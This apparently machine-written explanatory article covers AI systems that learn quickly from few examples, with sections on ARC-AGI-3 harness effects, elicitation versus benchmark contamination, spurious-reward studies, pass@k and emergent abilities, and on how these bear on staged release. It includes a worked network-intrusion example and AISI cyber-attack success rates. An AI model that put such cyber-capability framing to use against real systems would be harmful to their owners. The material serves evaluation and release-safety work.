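# Staged release and trust decisions when an AI system appears to learn quickly from limited data

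## What fast learning from little data is, and which decisions it affects

Some AI systems get much better at a task after a handful of examples, a short manual or an hour or two of practice. This affects decisions about access and trust as well as engineering. Developers decide who may use a system, and for what, largely based on tests, which measure what the system can do at the time. If a few dozen examples can take it from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, the test result quickly goes out of date, and anyone who can supply the examples can change what the system can do.

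### What changes when a model learns

The systems concerned are mostly large language models, which take in text and produce text, including commands to other software. A model's responses depend on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that turn its input into output. Training means running data through the model and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the output. In the first and largest round, pre-training, the model is trained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to co-found Safe Superintelligence, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that pre-training is appealing because there is a great deal of data and nobody has to think hard about which data to use. The changes to the weights last, and every user of the finished model gets the same weights until the developer issues new ones.

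Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Like the original training, it makes lasting changes to the weights, but only in the fine-tuned copy.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights for good, but the model learns from grades instead of from text to imitate. In Sutskever's account, the model gets a problem, takes perhaps thousands of steps and produces a solution; a grader scores the solution, and the score then adjusts every step that led to it. Until the score arrives the model learns nothing, so the simple version of the method needs a great many attempts. Sutskever expects developers to shorten the wait with a value function, an estimate made along the way of how well things are going. (A chess player who loses a piece does not have to finish the game to know that something went wrong.)

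A model can also improve without any change to its weights. In-context learning is improvement from material in the prompt, such as worked examples, a manual, or a record of earlier attempts. The improvement lasts only while that material stays in the prompt. It doesn't carry over to a new conversation, but anyone who has the material can bring the skill back by pasting it in again.

Continual learning continues after release, through changes to the weights or through stored memory, and what the system learns is meant to last. In practice, the line between this and in-context learning is blurry. Many models now work as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools, keeping notes and files as they go. Within one task, this is in-context learning because the weights do not change. If the notes carry over to the next task, it becomes continual learning, possibly without anyone having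 decided that it should.

### Sample efficiency and the learning curve

Sample efficiency is how few examples or attempts a system needs to reach a given level of skill. It is usually shown with a learning curve, which plots skill (the share of test tasks solved, say) against the number of examples. The number of examples at which the curve first reaches a chosen score measures the system's sample efficiency at that score. Which of two systems is more sample-efficient can depend on the score chosen, because their curves can cross. One system may need fewer examples than another to reach 50% but more to reach 80%.

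Take an invented case. A developer's new model solves 12 of 100 unseen tasks without help. Staff then put 40 worked examples in the prompt, none of which come from the test, and the model solves 68 of the 100. That is a gain of 56 tasks, or 1.4 per example on average, and the average hides nearly everything of interest, because two points do not make a curve. The model may have reached 60 after the first five examples and then levelled off. Or it may have sat near 12 until the thirtieth and still be climbing steeply at the fortieth. If 50 tasks is the score that matters, the developer knows only that 40 examples are enough to pass it. (It is also possible that the examples merely brought out knowledge that training had already put there.)

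A high score and a steep curve are different things, and *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, keeps them apart. It gives agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks and fits the average score after time $t$ with the formula

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\text{max}}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S_{\text{max}}$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and $\beta$ sets how steeply it climbs. At twice $t_{\text{mid}}$, a system has reached two thirds of the ceiling if $\beta = 1$ and four fifths if $\beta = 2$. The curve fits averages over many tasks very closely. Single tasks are much messier, and a developer looking at one new skill should expect long plateaus, jumps and some regressions.

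For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 29.7 after two hours and 39.3 after twelve, while GLM-5.1 scored 26.0 and 37.4. GPT-5.4 was ahead both times, but GLM-5.1 gained more in the ten hours between, 11.4 points compared with 9.6. Part of that difference may be due to the GPT-5.4 service becoming less available in the later half of the experiment.

To compare how fast successive generations of models learn, the ByteDance team picked 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about equally badly (6.87 points out of 100 on average) and measured how much the scores rose over two hours. This gain grew roughly eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the leading models shows it doubling about every three months. The gain is an imperfect measure of sample efficiency because the budget is in hours, and a model that submits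 more attempts per hour gets more feedback. But more attempts do not seem to explain the trend, because a larger share of the later models' submissions beat the previous best.

A rising best score doesn't prove learning either, because repeated attempts can raise it by chance. The team therefore compared two ways of giving Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, 12 hours on 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0, while the best of six separate two-hour runs, with everything wiped in between, scored 36.1. The model could also learn within each short run, so the 6.9-point gap measures only what it gained by carrying its experience past the two-hour mark.

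### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are what the system has built in before it starts, and experience is the data and practice it then gets. Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the tasks are from anything the system has prepared for. Under this definition, if two systems reach the same score, the more intelligent one is the one that needed fewer priors and less experience to reach it.

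Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but more extreme.

Sample efficiency accounts only for the experience in Chollet's definition, and usually only for the most recent part of it. The model in the invented case saw 40 examples, but it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. Its steep learning curve shows how much it can now learn from 40 examples, which is what someone deciding on access needs to know, but is weak evidence that it is a good learner in Chollet's sense.

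Some papers question whether the definition captures intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one way intelligence shows itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that a definition that relies on one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that puzzle.

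### ARC-AGI-3, a public test of learning something unfamiliar

The puzzles come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest benchmark, a set of small turn-based games. At each turn the model receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and responds with a key press, an undo or a click on one cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before.

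The score depends on how many actions the model takes as well as which levels it completes. For each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a fairly good first-time human needed by the number the model took, then squares the result. If the human took 10 actions and the model took 100, the model gets $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. If the model took 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so a model that completes only the first three of five levels can get at most 40% for that game.

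*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's earlier technical report, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. This is roughly right, because the count includes the moves a model uses to find out how the game works as well as those it uses to win, and blind trial and error adds many moves. But thinking between moves is not counted, so the score measures how much interaction with the game a model needs, not how much computing.

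When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games, which the foundation holds back for testing commercial models, was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. That figure comes from the foundation's April revision of the paper. By July the best verified score was 7.78%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

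The 62.7% comes from the foundation's Standard harness. A harness is the software that gives a model observations and determines what it keeps from one turn to the next. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model chooses to write. The March runs worked in much the same way, with a prompt telling the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

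Astra also scored 99.9% on a different harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features designed by the model's own developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. These features have a very large effect. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, well above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July how two such settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison and acknowledged that TNW's own launch coverage had made it. When both models use the Standard harness,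 the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large.

The 99.9% is a valid measure of how well Astra does with the memory features its developer built for it, which is a different question. Someone approving a product probably cares more about this question, provided the product includes those features. More specialised harnesses deserve more suspicion. The foundation found that one from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. In a case like that, the people who wrote the harness did much of the learning.

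At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Testing it at that setting on the 55 semi-private games cost $17,332, or about $315 a game, while the human testers cost about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A system that learns from few examples can still need a lot of computing. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, which the real world mostly lacks.

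### The decisions that a fast learner raises

In the invented case, the developer's model went from 12 to 68 on 40 examples. The developer has several decisions to make and can make them separately. For example, a company might reasonably start using the model on its own code next week but wait months before releasing it to the public.

1. Whether to continue training. More training could raise the starting score, the steepness of the curve, or both, and the developer does not yet know where the present curve levels off.
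2. Whether to allow internal use, meaning real work by the developer's own staff. They have worked examples in abundance, so the figure that describes the model in their hands is nearer 68 than 12, and may be higher.
3. Whether to admit outside testers, who will bring material that nobody inside thought of. OpenAI began this way with GPT-5.6 in June 2026, showing it first to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports.
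4. Whether to open the model to the public. From then on the developer no longer chooses the examples. It can still withdraw a model that runs on its own servers: Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after release, when the US government barred foreigners from using it, and restored it on 1 July. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, there is no such second chance. Sutskever, who pictures a future system as an eager 15-year-old that learns its jobs after release, expects a gradual release under any plan.
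5. Whether to grant more autonomy, so that the model takes on longer or riskier work with fewer checks. A model that solves 68 tasks still fails 32, and the score does not show whether a person would notice the failures in time, or whether the model keeps to its instructions while it learns.

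## Telling new learning from knowledge the system already had

In the invented case, a model went from solving 12 tasks to solving 68 after 40 worked examples. The right response from the developer depends on what caused the gain of 56 tasks. There are four possible explanations, and more than one can apply at once.

1. The model has a new skill. It could not do these tasks before, and the examples taught it how.
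2. The model already had the skill and the examples brought it out. Elicitation is the name for doing this on purpose, to get the best performance a model is already capable of.
3. The test material was in the training data. The model has seen the tasks or close copies of them, perhaps with solutions, and the examples help it to recall them. Researchers call this contamination.
4. The test has a shortcut. The score went up for a reason that has little to do with the skill. For example, the grader may reject right answers in the wrong format, and the examples happen to show the right one.

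Most of the public evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and from small open-weight models, which outsiders can retrain.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, on one problem. They used reinforcement learning with a program that gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. The method needs very few examples but many attempts. Each training step used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy, for a total of about two million attempts over 2,000 steps.

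Training on the best single problem, about a circle and a line, raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same score.

Another problem, about the wind pressure on a sail, did nearly as well, though it is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics. The untrained model could already do everything except reliably take the cube root of 2,048 at the end. It reached 12.7, the right answer to one decimal place, in 57.8% of 128 attempts. The dataset's answer, which the model was marked against in training, was 12.8, which is slightly wrong.

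The researchers also tried weaker kinds of help with the same 1.5B model:

| What the model got | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| Four standard examples in the prompt | 49.8 | 18.0 |
| The sail problem in the prompt, with a solution the model wrote | 59.0 | 25.5 |
| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
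| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for the correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| Training on 1,209 problems, with a reward for correct answers | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The fourth row matters most. Rewarding any answer the grader could read, right or wrong, produced 29.4 of the 36.8 points that training on the sail problem added on MATH-500. A likely reason is that the untrained model ended up to 40% of its MATH-500 responses by repeating itself, and so may never have reached an answer. This gain could be called a shortcut or elicitation. A model that finishes its answers is more useful, but it doesn't know more mathematics. The remaining 7.4 points depended on rewarding the correct answer, and elicitation is the natural explanation for them.

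The effect was much smaller in Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 45.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems raised it only to 43.2%. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology. This wider improvement fits elicitation better than new skill, since a mathematics problem contains no biology to learn.

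### Random rewards and leaked tests

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed the useful information from the reward. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at about 50% on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points. Rewarding only a particular wrong answer to each question added 24.1, and rewarding answers by coin toss, which gives no information about which answers are right, added 21.4.

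The same rewards mostly had no effect or a harmful one on Llama models and on OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They also helped Qwen much less on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data. Every reward except the correct one changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released in May 2025, after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%.

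They then generated new arithmetic problems, with up to 20 steps each, and repeated the training on those with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards produced steady gains, and the trained model eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. Rewards that favoured wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

Shao and colleagues favour clipping as the explanation for how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing tendencies. Clipping limits how far one update can move the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). Wu and colleagues give an example with a limit of 20%. If a token has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Updates that raise the token's probability therefore never hit the limit, but updates that lower it can, so over many random updates the model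 does more of what it already tended to do.

The two groups disagree about what this training strengthens in Qwen. Shao and colleagues point to its habit of writing Python code as it reasons, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they did not, and training on random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% or more. Wu's group thinks the training mainly strengthens recall of memorised answers.

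*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) takes a third view, arguing that clipping is too weak to explain the gains and that strong models hold up well when trained on random rewards because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident.

Work from 2026 supports parts of each view. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also improves after training on wrong rewards, while Llama and OLMo do not. It interprets this as a sign of contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping.

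*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that contamination is not the whole explanation. The researchers tested saved copies of an OLMo model from successive stages of its original training on synthetic problems, which cannot have leaked into its training data. Random rewards did little to improve the early copies but sometimes greatly improved copies from the later stage, when the developers had switched to selected, task-focused data.

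In one version, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on real problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. These best runs are unusual. In a related experiment, the best of 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points.

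For Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, the contamination evidence is hard to dismiss, because mathematical skill doesn't explain how a model could complete half of a set of problems word for word. But Mao's results show that random rewards can also bring out a general skill on problems the model has never seen. The random rewards don't teach the model new mathematics in any of these accounts.

The "before" scores in this literature are also questionable. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers, including the one-example and random-reward studies, and found that most reported starting scores well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardised tests. In several cases, the untrained model, when tested properly, scored higher than the trained one. They acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because some of the official scores used examples in the prompt. Even so, these models'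 starting scores are very easy to change. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by about 19 points over the default prompt, without any training.

### A language learned from one book

In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues tested models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that the models had not been trained on. With a grammar of Kalamang in its prompt, a model could translate between Kalamang and English. Neither contamination nor elicitation can easily explain this result, since the model had no knowledge of Kalamang to recall.

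Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, investigated whether the improvement in translation came from the grammar book's explanations of how the language works or from its translated example sentences. Almost all of it came from the example sentences. The researchers found no evidence that the models could make effective use of the explanations for translation, and got similar results with Nepali and Guarani. A conventional translation system fine-tuned for the task performed about as well as a language model with the book.

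So the learning was real, but narrower than "the model read a grammar and learned the language" suggests. The experiment used 2024 models, and later ones may learn more from explanations. It is also easy to copy: a developer whose model improves after reading a manual can remove the explanations, then the examples, and see which removal hurts performance more.

### Many attempts by the untrained model

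Elicitation makes a prediction that developers can test. If the skill was already there, the untrained model should sometimes succeed without help, given enough tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. To estimate pass@k for one problem, testers make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out the chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ include a success:

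$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average over all the problems. Large values of $k$ reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (pass@1), but the original models solved more when given many attempts (pass@$k$ at large $k$). Yue's group concluded that the training made good solutions more frequent but added none that the original model could not produce.

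They found that distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one, can by contrast add ways of reasoning that the model did not have. This affects how to interpret LIMO and s1, two projects from 2025 that each fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model on about a thousand worked solutions or fewer and reported large gains in competition mathematics. The LIMO team argued for elicitation, which is the obvious explanation with so few examples. However, the small number of examples is weaker evidence of elicitation here than in Wang's experiment, because stronger models wrote many of the solutions and a long written solution carries far more information than a grade of 1 or 0. Both projects also started from Qwen2.5, so contamination could again have raised their scores on older benchmarks.

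Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied what reinforcement learning changes within a response. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. Before training, the model solved 10.0% in one attempt and 30.0% in at least one of 16 attempts. After training, it solved 19.3% and 40.0%. The researchers then had the untrained model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the one-attempt gain. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright" alone recovered 35% of that gain.

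The untrained model could write 96% of a good solution but needed the trained model to make a few decisions along the way, which blurs the line between eliciting an existing skill and teaching a new one. Two methods that relied on the untrained model's own preferences recovered much less of the gain.

Several papers from 2026 dispute Yue's conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that, after reinforcement learning, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts. The model lost the ability to solve other problems during the same training, so its overall pass@256 could fall even as it began solving new ones.

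Chance could explain some of the first part of this evidence. A model that solves a problem once in 500 tries on average has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it would solve some such problems in a second round of tests even without training. In the paper's other experiment, which doesn't have this weakness, training only on questions that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on difficult benchmarks.

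*Ring-Zero* (2026) describes two phases in the training of a model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rises in the first phase and levels off in the second, while pass@1 keeps climbing. This is compatible with much of what Yue's group saw, if most of the gain in pass@1 comes in the second phase. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the final score along with which problems the model could solve before training but not after. On present evidence, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities reliable and sometimes adds to them.

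Pass@k can also overstate what a system is able to do, because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the correct answer about 23% of the time. Someone has to read a sample of the successful attempts and check that the reasoning leads to the answer.

### Checking the jump from 12 to 68

In the invented case, the developer put its 40 examples in the prompt, so "untrained" here means the same model without those examples. The developer can run six checks.

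1. Repeat the first test properly. Tell the model what format to use, give it enough room to finish, and use the recommended settings, but no examples. If it now solves 55 tasks, most of the gain came from a badly run first test. If it still solves about 12, the format is probably not the explanation.

2. Write fresh tasks of the same difficulty and run the model on them with and without the examples. ARC-AGI-3's held-back games serve the same purpose. If the score goes from 10 to 15 instead of from 12 to 68, the old tasks had probably leaked. If the jump is about as large as before, memory of particular tasks can't account for it. The developer can also give the model the first 60% of each old task, as Wu's group did, and see whether it completes the rest.

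3. Scramble the labels by attaching each worked solution to the wrong task. If the model still solves about 65, the examples were only showing it the subject or the format, which points to elicitation or a shortcut. A fall to 15 means that the content of the solutions matters. But it doesn't prove that the model learned a new skill, because wrong solutions can also mislead a model that already has it. A third run with the tasks alone and no solutions helps to separate the two.

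4. Try a second model family, trained by another company on different data. If only the first model improves, the gain depends on something it already had, whether a skill or a memory of the test. A similar jump in both suggests that the information is in the examples, or that the test has a shortcut open to any model. (Two companies may also have collected the same leaked test from the web, so this check works best on the fresh tasks.)

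5. Measure the score at 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 examples, with several random selections at each number. A jump to 60 after one or two examples looks like elicitation or format, since one or two examples can't teach much. A steady climb through 15, 22, 35 and 50 looks more like learning from the material. If the score depends heavily on which examples the model gets, the developer should find out what the good ones have in common.

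6. Give the model 256 attempts, without examples, at each of the tasks it solves only with them. If there are 56 such tasks and it solves 50 of them at least once, by sound reasoning, nearly all of the skill was already there. If it solves three, new skill becomes the best explanation for the rest. No successes in 256 attempts still leaves room for a success rate of up to about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. The check takes 14,336 runs, which is affordable for short answers and may not be for tasks that last hours.

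Real results will probably be mixed. Suppose better instructions raise the starting score from 12 to 30, and fresh tasks give about the same scores as the old ones. That leaves 38 tasks that the model solves only with the examples, but it solves 24 of them when given 256 unaided attempts. The developer could then attribute 18 of the original 56 to a poor first test and 24 to elicitation. The other 14 are candidates for new skill and deserve close study.

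### Whether "only elicitation" is good news

If the checks point to elicitation rather than new learning, that is partly reassuring about what the model might do next. If Yue's group is broadly correct, elicitation has a ceiling, which the developer can estimate by giving the model many unaided attempts. A model that acquires new skills from 40 examples has no measured ceiling, and someone could give it 40 examples from an untested subject.

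This result is worse for decisions already made. The model could solve 68 tasks when the test showed 12, so the developer has to review everything it approved based on the lower score. The developer also can't assume that a low score on another test means the model lacks the skill. Mao and colleagues had two copies of the OLMo model that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same training, with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

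Users may not need the 40 examples either. If they can check results automatically, for instance by running a program, they can make 256 attempts and keep one that succeeds. For those users, pass@256 describes the model better than pass@1.

Contamination makes a score unreliable as a measure of skill, but it does not show that the model is safe. If the memorised material is dangerous in itself, a model that can recite it is dangerous too.

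Models already released may have the same ability, especially those that share the new model's pre-training. The developer should therefore give them the same 40 examples before deciding what to do with the new one. If last year's model also jumps from about 10 to 60, holding back the new model does very little to limit access to this skill, and restricting the old model is more urgent. If the old model is open-weight, the developer can only warn the people it might affect. If last year's model stays at 10, the new model has gained the ability, and the decision about who gets access to it still matters.

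## Why an ability can appear suddenly

Suppose last year's model still completes only 10 tasks after seeing the same 40 examples, while the new model completes 68. If the ability grew steadily between the two models, better measurements could have given the developer some warning, but if it appeared all at once, perhaps nothing could have. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about which usually happens.

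### Abilities missing from smaller models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Size here mostly means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Accuracy on a task that requires such an ability stays at the level of guessing across several model sizes and then climbs steeply, so extrapolating from the small models does not predict how the large one will perform.

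One example is two- and three-digit arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights, while Google's LaMDA family needed 68 billion. So size alone does not determine when scores jump.

Another example shows the risk of explaining a failure too confidently. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at its largest size, 175 billion weights, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be why. Google's PaLM had the same general design but did better than guessing once it had 540 billion weights.

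The benefit of a prompting technique can also be emergent, appearing only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps (chain-of-thought prompting) beat ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion weights or more. Similarly, 40 worked examples might greatly help a model even if they didn't help its predecessor.

### The reply that scoring creates the jumps

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also made image-recognition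 networks seem to acquire sudden abilities by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

*Brain in a Vat* (2023) expresses the argument as a formula. If a model's underlying skill is $x$ and its test score is $x^n$, a few widely spaced measurements of the score will look like a jump even though $x$ rose steadily.

A task with 30 steps shows how strong the effect is. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes the task with probability

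$$P(\text{success}) = p^{30}$$

The table gives the same calculation for shorter and longer tasks.

| Chance of getting one step right | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.1% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 4% | almost 0% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% |

An increase in the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99 is modest, but it raises success on the 30-step task from 4% to 74%. On longer tasks, overall success stays low until the per-step rate is even higher, then rises more steeply.

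The formula assumes that the steps are equally hard and that the model can't repair a mistake. If one step is much harder than the others, the task's success rate depends mostly on that step. Repairing mistakes can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time but notices every failure and tries that step once more. Each step now succeeds with probability $1 - 0.1^2 = 0.99$, so the success rate on the whole task rises from 4% to 74%. A developer could cause that jump without changing the model, by adding a checking tool to the harness.

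Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, warning that exact-match scoring could hide steady improvement. They found that cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model gives the correct text more probability, improved even in models whose accuracy was no better than guessing. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The smooth improvement in loss also didn't help them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

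Smooth scores can also mislead. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues criticised the Brier score, which Schaeffer's group had used to make some jumps disappear. This score adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities a model gives and the right answer, so lower is better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5, while one that always gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's score is half the first's, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

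Du's group compared models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly they predict text, instead of by size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a review of the debate, quotes their conclusion that abilities appear once this loss reaches a tipping point, even when performance is scored continuously. The review also reports that Lu and colleagues object, attributing supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. If they are right, the abilities are less mysterious, but the developer still has a model that can use 40 examples and an older one that can't.

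Most recent work partly supports both sides. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that many reported jumps result partly from the choice of score or from mixing different tasks in one test, and that some others are real transitions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of models that improved sharply at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. It says researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

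*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides the most direct evidence for real jumps. It measures the probability that a model gives to the correct token, a continuous measure that should remove any artificial jump. It still finds that abilities arise sharply, both during training and from one model size to the next.

### Why a smooth gain is still sudden for whoever grants access

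Suppose the 30-step task is breaking into a company's network, and four successive models get single steps right 80%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the time. Those rates rise in a straight line, but the models complete the whole attack 0.1%, 0.8%, 4% and 21% of the time. In 20 test runs, the third model has a 42% chance of never succeeding, and its developer might reasonably write "cannot carry out the attack" in the approval document. The fourth model should succeed in about four of 20 runs.

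Schaeffer's argument does not make the gain any less sudden for the network's owner. An attacker who fails at step 29 usually gets very little, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure of what a user can do with the model. The step score is better for forecasting. A developer needs both, because one who tracks only the all-or-nothing score will be surprised by a gain that was already visible in the step score.

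The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, records both for a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which happens to have 32 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, those rates would correspond to about 98.4% and 96.3% per step. (With ten attempts each, the difference between the two models could easily be chance.)

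### Jumps that scoring does not explain

Some jumps happen while a single model is being trained, on tasks with no long chain of steps. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In one run, the network was nearly perfect on the training examples within about a thousand training steps, but no better than guessing on the rest of the table. After nearly a million training steps, its accuracy on the unseen examples rose to almost 100%. They called this grokking. Each answer is a single symbol, so errors multiplying across steps can't explain the delay.

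*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* distinguishes grokking from a sudden fall in training loss, because grokking comes after the training loss has levelled off. Someone watching only the training loss would have seen no change and might have stopped the run early. Nanda and colleagues later analysed a grokking network and found that the mechanism for the general solution had been forming gradually before the accuracy rose. This suggests that advance warning may be possible, but they had to work out the mechanism before they knew what to measure.

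A second case concerns in-context learning itself. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied induction heads. An attention head selects which earlier tokens the model uses. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and copies what came next. If "Okafor" followed "Ms" on the first page, the induction head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Ms".

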